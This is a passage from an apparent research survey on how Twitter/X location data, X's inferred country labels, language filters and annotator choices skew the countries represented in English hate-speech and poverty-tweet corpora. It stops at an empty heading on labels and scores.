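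Kruspe and colleagues found that coordinates from Twitter's own apps declined gradually over the two years after the company's June 2019 announcement, probably because some people kept using old versions. The place field showed no comparable decline. The American studies of who geotags therefore describe the habits of 2013 and 2014, when people used a feature that Twitter's apps have since dropped. These studies are good evidence that people who disclose their location differ from people who don't, but poor evidence of how they differ today.

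Location software has also become dated. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most tools had been trained and tested on English tweets from almost a decade earlier, often American ones. They found that a tool's performance depended on a tweet's language, country and date.

### Guessing the location from other evidence

Recent methods can place many of the profile entries that simple matching misses. Masis and O'Connor used a language model to turn each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. For every place in a database, they averaged the embeddings of the entries written by people who had tweeted from there. Their program assigns a new entry to the place with the closest average, or to none if no average is close enough. It named the right country for 67.8 percent of the test entries, compared with 43.5 percent for Carmen 2.0, the updated version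 of the lookup program described earlier.

A stricter limit on closeness makes the program right more often but leaves more users unplaced. Among the 23 countries with the most test data, having fewer training examples did not seem to lower a country's score. This is encouraging for entries like "Lagos", since the program learns what people in a place type, but it cannot place users who leave the field empty.

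To place those, researchers have to use the text of the tweets. In a week of tweets from August 2021, Kruspe and colleagues found a recognisable place name in about 6 percent, roughly 30 times as many as had a geotag. But people often mention places where they are not. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) points out that a post may name an origin, a destination or a place used for comparison. For example, a Kenyan who compares Nairobi's homeless people with those in Los Angeles mentions both cities.

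When a tweet has no place name, a program can still guess its origin from vocabulary and subject matter, but this can easily exaggerate the dominant region's share. Suppose 1,000 tweets read "the government should help the poor", and 70 percent of such tweets are American. The best single guess for each one is the United States, so a program that always gives its best guess assigns all 1,000 there. Adding up the probabilities instead gives the correct total of 700, though it doesn't show which tweets those are. A researcher who wants regional shares should therefore use probabilities rather than assign each tweet to one country.

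Guessing location from vocabulary also creates a problem for anyone who studies varieties of English. The program will recognise Nigerians who write in a distinctly Nigerian way but may classify the others as Americans. The resulting corpus would make Nigerian English look more uniform than it is, and a classifier's score on it would be weak evidence of how well the classifier handles Nigerians who write standard English.

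Researchers can also estimate where a user lives from the user's friends, since people tend to follow others who live nearby. Huang and Carley found that this works less well for users who don't geotag, the ones researchers most need to place, because fewer of their followers geotag. On average, 37 percent of a geotagging user's followers also geotag, compared with 23 percent of the followers of a user who doesn't.

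Methods that combine several kinds of evidence can place most users. Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Not in My Backyard*, collected 16,472 posts from X about homelessness in ten American cities, and only 81 had coordinates. Their procedure, which infers location in several stages, placed about 80 percent of the users in their subsample from 2025, about double the 38 percent in the migration study. But this result doesn't show how well the procedure would place people outside the United States, in Kampala or Karachi for example.

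Some recent language models can also locate photographs. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested several on 300 images and rated Gemini 2.5 Pro best overall. For every model, the average error was much larger than the median because a minority of guesses were very far off. The paper suggests that this happens when a model recognises, for example, Spanish colonial architecture and has to choose between Mexico City, Lima and Madrid. A wrong choice puts the photograph in the wrong country, and often on the wrong continent. Models from 2026 are probably more accurate, but many posts have no photograph. The paper also treats the ability as a threat to privacy, and some people presumably leave the location field empty because they don't want strangers to know where they live.

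Researchers can test these methods only on users whose location they already know. Huang and Carley found that 56 percent of geotagging users also had a recognisable place in their profile, compared with 36 percent of other users. Geotagging users also write more, and *Confounds and Consequences* found that this makes them easier to locate from their text. A method that places 80 percent of geotagging users correctly will probably do worse on people with empty profiles, and the test can't show how much worse, or in which countries.

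## X's country labels: location inferred by the platform since November 2025

Since November 2025, most public profiles on X have shown a country or region that the platform inferred, even if the user left the location field empty. Researchers can use these labels to locate many of the users whom profile matching misses, and to check whether the location a user typed into a profile is true.

### What the label shows

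The label is part of the "About this account" panel, which X began rolling out on 21 November 2025. Anyone can open the panel by clicking a user's join date. The panel also shows how often the account has changed its username and how it connects to X, for example through a particular country's app store. According to help text quoted by Social Media Today, X infers the location from the account's "aggregated IP addresses". Each internet provider holds known blocks of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, so a platform can look up the country a connection probably comes from. The label for the nurse from Manila who works in Dubai would probably be the United Arab Emirates, which neither her profile nor her holiday geotag revealed.

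Users can choose to show a region, such as South Asia, instead of a country, but they can't turn the label off. Researchers can count someone who shows only "Africa" towards Africa's share of a corpus, but not towards a particular country's, such as Nigeria's. Government accounts with a grey check mark show no location. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said this was to prevent terrorist attacks on leaders.

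X also adds a warning when it suspects that a user is using a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through another server, often in another country. Privacy Guides' *X (Twitter) Now Shows Your Account's Country/Region* (2025) suggests that X checks connections against a list of addresses known to belong to VPNs. If so, X would show the wrong country without a warning when a user's VPN isn't on the list.

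The first labels contained errors. Bier said that X had estimated some locations with an outdated database. X soon removed another item from the panel, the country where the user had created the account, which Bier admitted was unreliable for old accounts. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) reports that X listed three NBC journalists as "based in" places they had recently visited, and listed someone who identifies as a journalist in Gaza as based in Poland. Some reports of errors were false. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* describes claims that the panel placed the US Department of Homeland Security in Israel, though X had never shown a location for that account.

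Bier said the labels would be 99.99 percent accurate after an update. Ortutay (2025), in *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA*, notes that nobody could independently verify this and that a VPN can hide a user's true location.

Researchers should also check whether X labels accounts it can't place as American. Before the launch, X already kept a private country setting for each account, which defaulted to the United States when X couldn't determine the country, according to X's *How to change your country settings*. The help text for the new labels mentions only IP addresses. If the labels use the same default, they would overstate the American share by including accounts that could be anywhere.

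Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) objects that X published people's locations without meaningful consent. The organisation worries most about journalists and activists who have fled countries whose governments may still pursue them. It asked X to withdraw the feature or let users opt out, and noted that X had not said whether it assessed the feature's effect on human rights beforehand. A corpus that stores each author's label adds to this risk because it preserves the location even if the user deletes the account. Researchers who only need regional shares can publish the totals and discard the individual labels.

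### Accounts that claim to be American

In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) compared the labels with what users had written in their profiles. They started from 2.9 million users in three collections made before the launch, so users could not yet have edited their profiles in response to the labels. One collection was about the 2024 American election, another contained posts asking chatbots for fact-checks, and the third was about misinformation and conspiracy theories.

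The researchers used GPT-5 mini to find 261,250 accounts whose user location field gave a location in the United States and whose biography showed an interest in American politics. They looked up the country labels for these accounts and found 4,100 eligible accounts with a label outside the United States. They compared these with a random sample of 4,100 accounts whose profile and label agreed.

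The mismatched accounts make up 1.6 percent of the 261,250. Chuai and colleagues caution that their sample can't show how common false locations are on X, and it covers only politically engaged accounts that claimed to be American. Some of the mismatches may also be mistakes by the language model. When the researchers used a larger model to check 200 of its answers, its precision in naming countries was 0.835. If it had misread 1 percent of the 261,250 profiles as American when their owners lived elsewhere, it would have produced about 2,600 false mismatches.

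The labels can be wrong too. X's VPN warning appeared on 36 percent of the mismatched accounts and 7.6 percent of the matched ones. A VPN could make a real American appear to be in the Netherlands, or make a Nigerian posing as an American appear to be in the United States. The warnings are hard to reconcile with Bier's figure of 99.99 percent accuracy, unless the figure excludes accounts with warnings or nearly all of those accounts are labeled correctly anyway.

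Nigeria was the most common label among the mismatched accounts, followed by Canada, the United Kingdom, "Africa" and India. The table groups the accounts by continent and shows how much their posting changed after the launch, compared with the matched accounts.

| Location on the label | Mismatched accounts | Share | Change in posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,079 | 26% | −1.0% (could be chance) |
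| Asia | 1,069 | 26% | −24.4% |
| Africa | 915 | 22% | −29.2% |
| North America outside the US | 644 | 16% | −4.4% |
| South America | 254 | 6% | −4.7% (could be chance) |
| Oceania | 139 | 3% | −6.6% (could be chance) |

Overall, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1 percent less than they would have if they had followed the matched accounts' trend. The researchers counted posts and replies for seven weeks before the launch and fourteen weeks after. The mismatched accounts' posting may already have been declining slightly before the launch, but a method that relies less on the two groups having had similar trends still estimated a fall of roughly 9 percent. Readers reposted and replied to each post about as much as before, perhaps because few open the profile where the label appears.

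Chuai and colleagues interpret the regional pattern as a sign of deliberate deception. Someone who lists Chicago in their profile but is labeled as being in the United Kingdom may have moved to London, and has little reason to stop posting when the label appears. They argue that this explanation is less likely for accounts in Africa and Asia, which reduced their posting the most. The argument is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is indirect. Some mismatches are clearly innocent, including 41 accounts in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, which X lists separately from the United States.

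Money is probably a common motive. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, said in an NPR report that an influencer based in the United States can earn more than one in India or Russia. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, links the growth of such accounts to X's decision to pay people for viral posts and mentions operators in Bangladesh, India and Vietnam. In the study, the mismatched accounts posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than the matched ones but leaned no further left or right.

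### What false locations do to regional shares

If an account run from Nigeria or Bangladesh claims to be American, a corpus that locates users by their profiles will count its posts towards North America instead of Africa or South Asia. Ortutay describes a Barron Trump fan account with over 580,000 followers whose profile gave its location as "Mar A Lago", Donald Trump's estate in Florida. X's label placed the account in Eastern Europe. A geocoder that recognises the estate would count all the account's posts as American.

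False locations have little effect on the figures for a large country, but they could noticeably distort those for small countries. Suppose 1.6 percent of the 326,993 American sentences in the poverty collection came from people elsewhere, in the same regional mix as the mismatched accounts. The United States would lose about 5,200 sentences, and its share of the collection would drop by less than half a percentage point. About 1,200 of those sentences would be African. If they were all Nigerian, Nigeria's count would rise by 11 percent, and the ratio of American to Nigerian sentences would fall from 31 to 1 to about 27.5 to 1. The earlier estimates of English speakers imply a ratio of 3 to 1. About 23 percent of the "American" sentences would have to be Nigerian to produce that ratio, so false locations explain very little of the American lead.

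The subject of the corpus matters more. On average, 3.8 percent of a mismatched account's original posts were about cryptocurrency, compared with 1.0 percent for a matched account, and 1.7 percent were scams, compared with 0.2 percent. Both groups wrote roughly the same number of original posts. If 1.6 percent of self-described American accounts are based elsewhere, they would supply about 6 percent of the "American" posts about cryptocurrency and about 12 percent of the scams. A scam detector trained on such a corpus would learn from many posts whose stated origin is false.

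### American or Nigerian English?

Suppose a man in Lagos claims on his profile to live in Texas. The label shows where he connects to the internet, but neither it nor the profile shows where he learned English. If he grew up in Nigeria, his English is Nigerian, and counting it as American would be a mistake. His posts may still be poor evidence of how Nigerians write, because he has reason to avoid local expressions and may copy posts from real Americans or have a language model write them.

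Two of the five scam posts that Chuai and colleagues print as examples contain Nigerian expressions. One asks readers to "drop aza", slang for sharing bank account details, and the other includes "knack am", which is Nigerian Pidgin. Both posts came from accounts that claimed to be in the United States, though the researchers don't give the accounts' country labels. A corpus that takes locations from profiles would count this use of "aza" as American English.

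Chuai and colleagues measured the topics and toxicity of the mismatched accounts' posts, but not which variety of English they used. Researchers could test this by comparing the mismatched accounts labelled Nigeria with people who openly say they live in Nigeria and with Americans whose profile and label agree. Until someone does, the safest choice for a study of English varieties is to drop mismatched accounts. This would remove few accounts if the mismatch rate is close to 1.6 percent, but some would belong to Americans abroad, whose profiles are probably the better guide to their English. A test of a moderation system should keep the mismatched accounts as a separate group, because the system will have to moderate their posts too.

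A match between a user's profile location and X's country label doesn't show which variety of English they write, either. If a Nigerian student in Houston lists Houston as her location, her profile matches the label, but she may still write Nigerian English.

### Getting the labels and the posts

Chuai and colleagues say that the labels cover a much larger fraction of users than the user location field, but they give no figure. In the collections described earlier, about 60 percent of users had filled in the field, and simple matching could place only some of those. Because the labels reflect recent location, adding them to the poverty tweets of 2022 would show where users have been living lately, which may not be where they lived when they posted. Users whose accounts have since disappeared would have no label.

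X's developer documentation offers no obvious way to download the labels in bulk. The user fields listed in a May 2026 version of X's *Data Dictionary* include the location that users type themselves but not the one that X infers. X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog, records no such addition up to June 2026. Chuai and colleagues collected labels from the profiles of 261,250 accounts, so a large study is possible, but they don't describe the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it.

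The posts themselves have become expensive. In February 2026 X introduced pay-per-use pricing, and by July it charged half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile. By November, X had capped these plans at 3 million posts a month. Customers who need more must negotiate an Enterprise contract, with volume-based pricing and a commitment to a certain level of use. At the July prices, the nearly 5 million posts and replies in the study by Chuai and colleagues would cost about $25,000. The 32.5 million tweets in the 2021 migration study would cost over $160,000 and take eleven months to collect under the cap.

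A flat price per post also makes under-represented countries expensive to study. Kenya supplied about one in 400 sentences in the poverty collection. If posts came in the same proportions, a researcher who couldn't filter by country would have to buy about 4 million posts, for $20,000, to find 10,000 from Kenya. Finding 10,000 from the United States would cost about $200. Searching only for geotagged posts would be cheaper but would again skew the sample toward the kinds of people who geotag.

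It is also unclear whether the pay-per-use plan is meant for academics. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) quotes developer terms that describe the plan as intended for hobbyists, people building prototypes or early products, and small applications. The passage doesn't mention research, and commercial use requires an Enterprise plan.

European law may soon give some researchers free access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to publicly accessible data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of the fine to X's treatment of researchers. The Commission found that X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed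 applications badly and tightly limited how much data researchers could get.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to provide API access and free data to researchers. Samuel (2026) warns in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that the Commission's acceptance doesn't guarantee access in practice. The US government is also joining an effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

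The country labels should count as publicly accessible data, since anyone can see them on a profile, but X may not agree to supply them in bulk. The purpose of the research also matters. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes the harm of X's restrictions as harm to research into systemic risks within the EU. A team studying how hate-speech detectors treat Nigerians in Europe could probably show that its work concerns those risks, but a team in Nairobi studying how Kenyans write to each other might have to pay full price.

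## English hate-speech datasets compared with Twitter users, social-media users and English speakers

The tweets in most English hate-speech datasets predate X's country labels, and many are no longer on the platform. Tonneau and colleagues therefore had to infer where users lived from geotags and profiles. They describe their 2024 survey as the first to measure how well such datasets represent the population that speaks the same language.

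The researchers found 143 candidate datasets in eight languages. They kept 75 that were documented, obtainable, and about hate speech rather than rudeness in general. English accounted for all the datasets published by 2016 but only 39 percent by 2023. This decline doesn't show whether the English datasets have become more balanced between countries.

### From 623,272 posts to 50,116

Of the 29 English datasets, 15 drew at least partly on Twitter. Their creators had usually removed location data to protect privacy, so the researchers needed the tweet IDs, which let anyone download a tweet again along with its author's profile. They obtained IDs for 9 of the 15.

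| Stage | Posts | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All posts in the 29 English datasets | 623,272 | |
| Unique tweets with an ID | 155,974 | 25% |
| Tweets with some location metadata | 64,057 | 41% |
| Tweets placed in a country | 50,116 | 78% |

The tweets that the researchers matched to a location are only 8 percent of all the posts, but the total includes 14 datasets with no tweets, which were collected from sites such as Reddit and Gab or written for research. The researchers matched 32 percent of the tweets with an ID to a location.

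The exclusions also matter because the six datasets without IDs include one with 80,000 tweets and another with about 25,000. Of the nine that remain, the largest has 100,000 English tweets and the next largest has 40,000, so the country results may depend heavily on how two or three teams collected their data.

For tweets without a geotag, the researchers ran the author's profile location through Google's geocoder. One of them then checked the results by hand, reading 50 entries per language that the geocoder had placed in a country and 50 that it hadn't.

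| Result of the check | English | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct profile entries placed in a country | 59% | 71% | 66% |
| Placed entries with the right country | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Unplaced entries that a person could have placed | 14% | 12% | 16% |

The English precision of 92 percent is based on 50 entries, so it has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. The check also counts each distinct entry once, so "London" has no more weight than a joke location that only one person typed. This is probably why the geocoder placed only 59 percent of English entries, while the researchers placed 78 percent of the tweets with metadata. The entries it missed typically used flag emojis or nicknames such as "Down Under" for Australia.

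Missing location data is therefore a larger source of uncertainty than the geocoder. Tonneau and colleagues retrieved no location metadata for 91,917 tweets, because the tweet was no longer available or the user had disclosed no location. They acknowledge that these tweets are probably not missing at random.

### Three reference populations

The researchers compared the 35,431 authors they had placed with Twitter users, with users of social media generally and with all speakers of English.

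For Twitter users, Tonneau and colleagues used the dataset from *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023), which contains 375 million tweets from 40 million accounts over 24 hours in September 2022. Pfeffer's team downloaded each tweet ten minutes after it was posted, so that tweets from different hours had the same time to disappear. About 17 million of the accounts tweeted in English, and Tonneau and colleagues could locate 5.9 million of them.

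Differences in how often people disclose their location distort the comparison with Twitter users less than the other two. If Nigerians disclose their location half as often as Americans, they will be undercounted at the same rate among the hate-speech authors and the Twitter users, so the representation ratio will stay roughly right. Facebook's audience figures and national language statistics don't have this undercount, so ratios based on them would make Nigeria look less represented than it is.

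A single day is still an imperfect sample of Twitter because it captures daily users better than occasional ones. Pfeffer and colleagues also found signs of automation in nearly 20 percent of the active accounts. Many of the hate-speech tweets predate that day by years.

Tonneau and colleagues measured the English-language social-media population as the number of people aged 13 and over whom advertisers can reach in English on Facebook and Instagram, which was 1.66 billion. They took the number of English speakers from a Wikipedia list of first- and second-language speakers by country, which totals 1.5 billion. The social-media audience can't be larger than the population that speaks the language, so either the two figures use different definitions of an English speaker or Facebook counts some people twice. A country's ratio may therefore change between the two comparisons just because the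 definition changes.

The United States supplied the most authors, followed by the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, India, Nigeria, South Africa, Germany, Ireland and Pakistan. Compared with both social-media users and English speakers, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada are over-represented, and India, Nigeria and Pakistan are under-represented. Richer countries are generally better represented.

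Counting tweets instead of authors changes the ranking. India moves ahead of Canada, and Hong Kong, which isn't among the top ten for authors, comes sixth. A fairly small number of people in Hong Kong must have written a lot of tweets, most of which probably come from the dataset of 40,000 tweets about prejudice against East Asians during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Oceania: few authors but a high ratio

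Oceania supplied about 1 percent of the tweets about poverty, roughly the same share as Africa or South Asia, but it has far fewer English speakers than either. The table shows how many of the 35,431 hate-speech authors would have to come from each country for a ratio of 1, using rough speaker numbers and a total of 1.5 billion English speakers.

| Country | English speakers | Share of all speakers | Authors needed for a ratio of 1 |
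|---|---|---|---|
| India | 125 million | 8.3% | 2,950 |
| Nigeria | 100 million | 6.7% | 2,360 |
| Australia | 25 million | 1.7% | 590 |
| New Zealand | 5 million | 0.3% | 120 |

Australia has more authors than India or Nigeria, although it has a fifth as many speakers as India and a quarter as many as Nigeria, so its ratio of authors to speakers must be at least five times India's and four times Nigeria's. New Zealand isn't in the top ten, while Ireland, which has about as many people, is. But New Zealand needs only 120 authors to be fully represented, and it could easily have that many without reaching the top ten.

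Australians are over-represented in the hate-speech datasets but probably not among people tweeting about poverty. In the poverty collection, they wrote 0.7 percent of all the sentences, which gives a ratio of 0.4 against the world's English speakers. They wrote 2.0 percent of the sentences that the rules placed in one of eight countries. Those countries have very roughly 700 million English speakers, about 3.6 percent of them Australian, so the ratio within the eight countries is about 0.6. It would be somewhat higher if the rules missed many people who typed only "Sydney". Dividing the 2.0 percent by Australians' share of the world's English speakers gives 1.2, but this compares a share of eight countries with a share of the world.

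### A correlation of 0.99 with large gaps

Tonneau and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between countries' shares of the English datasets and their shares of Twitter users, but they also report large gaps between the two. Both can be true because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not whether the shares are equal. One country with very large shares can also determine the correlation almost by itself.

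| Country | Share of platform users | Share of the corpus | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 1.25 |
| B | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| C | 10% | 3% | 0.3 |
| D | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| E | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |

The correlation between the two columns of shares is 0.99, although country D has only a fifth of the tweets it should have. Without country A, the correlation drops to 0.68. The United States is the equivalent of country A in the English datasets. The 0.99 correlation shows that the country with by far the most Twitter users also supplies by far the most hate-speech data, but not that Nigeria or Pakistan has its fair share of either.

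The correlations for Spanish and Arabic are much lower, at 0.43 and 0.21, because some large datasets were deliberately focused on Chile and Jordan, which have modest shares of Twitter's users.

### Who uses X

Much of the skew comes from the platform itself. Searchlab (2026), citing DataReportal, reports that advertisers could reach 433 million people on X in October 2026, including 77.3 million in the United States, 54.8 million in Japan, 22.9 million in India and 15.2 million in the United Kingdom. Intelpoint puts the figure for Nigeria at 7.57 million in January 2025, more than for all of Oceania. Africa as a whole had 4.8 percent of X's users.

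| Country | X's advertising audience | English speakers (rough) | Audience per 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.3 million | 300 million | 26 |
| United Kingdom | 15.2 million | 65 million | 23 |
| India | 22.9 million | 125 million | 18 |
| Nigeria | 7.6 million | 100 million | 8 |

These audiences include people who read without posting and people who post in other languages, so the Indian figure in particular overstates how many people tweet in English.

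The figures help to explain why the poverty collection has 31 American sentences for every Nigerian one. The United States has about 3 times as many English speakers as Nigeria, and an American English speaker is about 3.4 times as likely to be on X. That makes about ten American users for every Nigerian user and leaves a factor of 3 to explain:

3 × 3.4 × 3 ≈ 31

The last factor covers everything else, such as how often people tweet about poverty, which words they use and whether the matching rules can identify where they live. The calculation is rough because it applies audience figures from 2025 and 2026 to tweets from 2022. Nigeria's audience may also be changing. In a Reuters Institute survey of mainly English-speaking internet users there, 49 percent used X for news, up nine points from the year before.

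The number of X users in each country doesn't explain why Australia ranks above Nigeria in the hate-speech datasets. Nigeria now has more users, though that may not have been true when people wrote the tweets. The way researchers searched for tweets probably also affected the ranking.

### Keywords

Teams that collect Arabic and Spanish hate speech often choose a country deliberately. The largest Arabic dataset consists of tweets from users in Jordan's main cities, and a Spanish one uses Chilean insults as search terms. Creators of English datasets almost never mention a country, but their search terms can still favour one. Waseem and Hovy's search terms for *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), one of the nine datasets with IDs, included "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. They chose it because viewers posted sexist tweets about the female contestants.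 This must have brought in many Australians, though nobody has measured how much it contributed to Australia's third place.

Keyword searches also miss hatred specific to one country. Tonneau and colleagues mention the Fulani, an ethnic group that Nigerians often target online but that rarely appears in American or British hate speech. A search for American and British slurs would find few tweets attacking them.

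Searching by keyword can also raise an under-represented country's share of a corpus while making the data about that country worse. "Paki" is a racist slur in Britain but a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan. Searching for it would add tweets from Pakistan, but most would be harmless, and a British annotator might label them as hateful.

### Language filters

Dataset collectors pick out English tweets with language-identification programs trained largely on standard English, so these programs reject more of the English written in Accra or Manila.

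Pham, Pham and Meyers (2024), in *Towards Better Inclusivity*, tested this on tweets from seven cities. They gathered 100 tweets a day from each city between January and September 2022. Students from Ghana, India, Pakistan and the Philippines helped sort some of the tweets into six categories, from standard English to no English. For each city, the researchers selected 350 labelled tweets with at least 70 percent English words and ran three common language identifiers on them. The table shows the share of tweets that each identifier classified as English.

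| City | langid.py | spaCy | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| New York | 87% | 92% | 95% |
| Accra | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Islamabad | 70% | 86% | 82% |
| Singapore | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| New Delhi | 62% | 74% | 59% |
| Manila | 60% | 55% | 34% |

On average, the programs' acceptance rate was 20 to 33 percentage points lower for the tweets from the five Asian and African cities than for the tweets from London and New York.

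Part of this gap depends on what counts as English. Many of the rejected tweets mix English with another language, and Pham and colleagues count these as English because 82 of the 100 they sampled were at least half English. When they stopped counting mixed tweets as English, the gaps in accuracy shrank to between 7 and 12 points. Excluding mixed tweets also excludes Ghanaian Pidgin, which the annotators labelled as mixed because they had no other category for it. A corpus without Pidgin or mixed sentences would misrepresent how people in these cities tweet, though a collector who wants only monolingual English might accept the loss of the mixed tweets.

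Language filters affect some countries' shares much more than others. If Google's program filtered a corpus, New York tweets would be 2.8 times as likely to be kept as Manila tweets. They would be only about 1.2 times as likely to be kept as Accra tweets with any of the three programs. If Nigerian tweets are kept at the same rate as Ghanaian ones, language filters explain a small part of the remaining factor of 3 in the poverty collection. The matching rules could explain more. If they located Nigerians half as often as Americans, the two effects together would give a factor of 2.4. None of this is a direct measurement, because Pham and colleagues didn't test Nigerian tweets or the language code that Twitter assigns.

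Pham and colleagues report that Blodgett and O'Connor, in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), found that language identification worked less well on African-American English than on white Americans' English. Filters can therefore skew a corpus within the United States as well. In the same year, Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky proposed a language identifier that accounts for dialects in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*.

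Comparing a dataset with Twitter users can hide the effect of a language filter. The 24-hour dataset counts users as English-speaking if a program, probably Twitter's own, identified their tweets as English. If the program rejects a third of Manila's English tweets, those tweets are missing from both the hate-speech dataset and the data used to count Twitter users. The Philippines could then have a ratio of 1 against Twitter users even though both sources omit much of its English.

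### Deleted tweets

Pfeffer and colleagues estimate that people had sent close to 3 trillion tweets by autumn 2022 and that about two thirds of them were no longer accessible. Some users had deleted their tweets or made their accounts private, and Twitter had banned others. This is an educated guess by researchers who know the platform well, not an official figure.

Hateful tweets presumably disappear more often than others, since Twitter removed some of them for breaking its rules. If its moderators and software recognised American hate speech better than Nigerian, a larger share of the American tweets would have disappeared before Tonneau and colleagues looked them up. For example, if Twitter had removed half of the American tweets in a dataset and a quarter of the Nigerian ones, the ratio of American to Nigerian tweets would be a third lower among the surviving tweets than in the original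 dataset. Deletions by users could have had the opposite effect, and there is no good evidence on which effect was larger.

Deletion distorts the measurement more than it distorts the datasets. A team that downloaded a dataset's full text in 2017 still has the tweets that have since disappeared, and a detector trained on that copy learned from them. Only teams that start from the tweet IDs are limited to the tweets still available.

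### Where the annotators live

A tweet's label depends on who reads it, so Tonneau and colleagues also checked whether datasets reported where the annotators came from. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets reported the origin of both the tweets and the annotators, and the two overlapped at least partly. None of the English datasets reported both. Most named the platform the tweets came from but no country, and they often identified the annotators only by a crowdsourcing service, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose workers live all over the world.

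In the dataset of 80,000 English tweets for which the survey had no IDs, 48 percent of the annotators were in Venezuela, where most people speak Spanish. Few of them would know which words are insulting in Leeds or Lagos, even if they read English well. Other teams used annotators based only in the United States or only in the United Kingdom. That is reasonable if the tweets come from the same country, but nobody can check this without knowing where the tweets were from.

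Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between languages. Moroccan and Syrian Arabic differ so much that dataset creators have to consider who can read the tweets, whereas most English speakers can more or less understand one another. Researchers may also treat English as American by default, because most of the tweets and many of the researchers are American. The first explanation is less convincing for Spanish, whose speakers understand one another about as well as English speakers do.

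Annotators who understand every word can still disagree about whether a post is hateful. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung et al., 2024) compares the labels that people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States gave the same English posts. The labels from all five countries matched for only 56 percent of the posts. Adding tweets from Singapore to a dataset and having Americans label them would therefore improve the dataset's geographic balance without showing what Singaporeans consider hateful.

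Papers outside hate-speech research also often omit where their users come from. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, in *How Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich, and Democratic is Social Computing Research?*, examined 420 papers from a leading conference on social media and found that 181 didn't state the users' country. Relative to population, the United States was over-represented by a factor of 10.6, while India had only 0.36 times its proportionate share. To calculate these figures, the researchers had to assume that users in the 181 papers were distributed like the platform's users as a whole. The true American figure may well be higher, because English-language studies draw a larger share of Americans than the platform average.

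### Recommendations and their limits

Tonneau and colleagues recommend that dataset creators make clear which country their data represents, either by using local search terms or by collecting data only from users in a particular place. They also recommend hiring annotators from that country and describing them. Finally, they recommend publishing an anonymised version of each dataset and giving the full data to researchers on request, because they couldn't obtain some datasets, including five English ones.

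Stating which country a dataset comes from doesn't by itself make English datasets more balanced. If every team did this but most kept collecting American tweets, users would know about the skew and still lack Nigerian data. Merging existing datasets doesn't help much either. Tonneau has published a merged collection of the publicly available English datasets, with about 360,000 posts, but merging datasets that lean towards the same countries mainly produces a larger dataset with the same lean.

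Removing tweet IDs from a dataset protects the people who wrote the tweets, but it also means nobody can repeat the survey's country analysis on that dataset. Creators could still show where the tweets came from by publishing country totals and the number of tweets they couldn't assign to a country.

The survey's country results cover only Twitter. The researchers expect other sources such as Reddit to have a similar skew, but they didn't test this. They also point out that a country is an imperfect stand-in for a culture, especially for people who have migrated. They left out datasets in mixed languages, such as Hindi and English. Including those would probably raise the shares of India and Nigeria, where people often mix English with other languages, but the data might not be usable for an English-only detector.

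## Training a classifier on the dominant regions alone: the DRAX experiment

Curto and colleagues used DRAX to test whether the uneven country coverage found in the survey of hate-speech datasets makes detectors worse. They trained the same model twice, once on tweets from all six regional groups and once on tweets from only the North America and Other groups. Scores fell in every region with the second training set, most of all in Oceania and Africa, and the researchers concluded that balanced sampling matters. But the second set was less than half the size of the first, which could have lowered the scores by itself.

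### From 600,000 tweets to 1,816

The researchers used a topic model to find tweets to label. Only a small percentage of tweets about the poor are hostile, so annotators would have spent most of their time on non-hostile tweets if they had labelled a random sample. Searching for insults would have found only the hostility that uses those insults. The researchers ran the model on 600,000 random tweets from their collection, with the search terms hidden. The model found 142 topics and left about 42 percent of the tweets without one. The researchers then read typical words and tweets from the topics and chose 15 topics that seemed highly relevant to hostility.

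They drew tweets at random from each chosen topic, aiming for equal numbers from each region and each of the three months. Drawing equal numbers from each region, whatever its share of the raw data, is called uniform regional sampling. The targets were around 250 tweets for each of four broad topics and 100 for each of the other eleven, or about 350 per region across all topics. The actual regional totals range from 202 for South Asia to 379 for "Other".

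The smaller regions had too few tweets on some topics to supply an equal share. Each of the 142 topics had at least 500 tweets, and the one about blaming the poor was among the smallest, so it can't have had many more than that. South Asia, with 1 percent of the collection, would have supplied about 5 of them, fewer than the 17 needed for an equal share of 100.

Equal quotas also can't add subjects that the topic model missed. As in the eight-country comparison, a concern specific to one small region would rarely have had enough tweets to form a topic. The African tweets in DRAX are therefore mostly about subjects also common elsewhere.

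### Labels and overall scores

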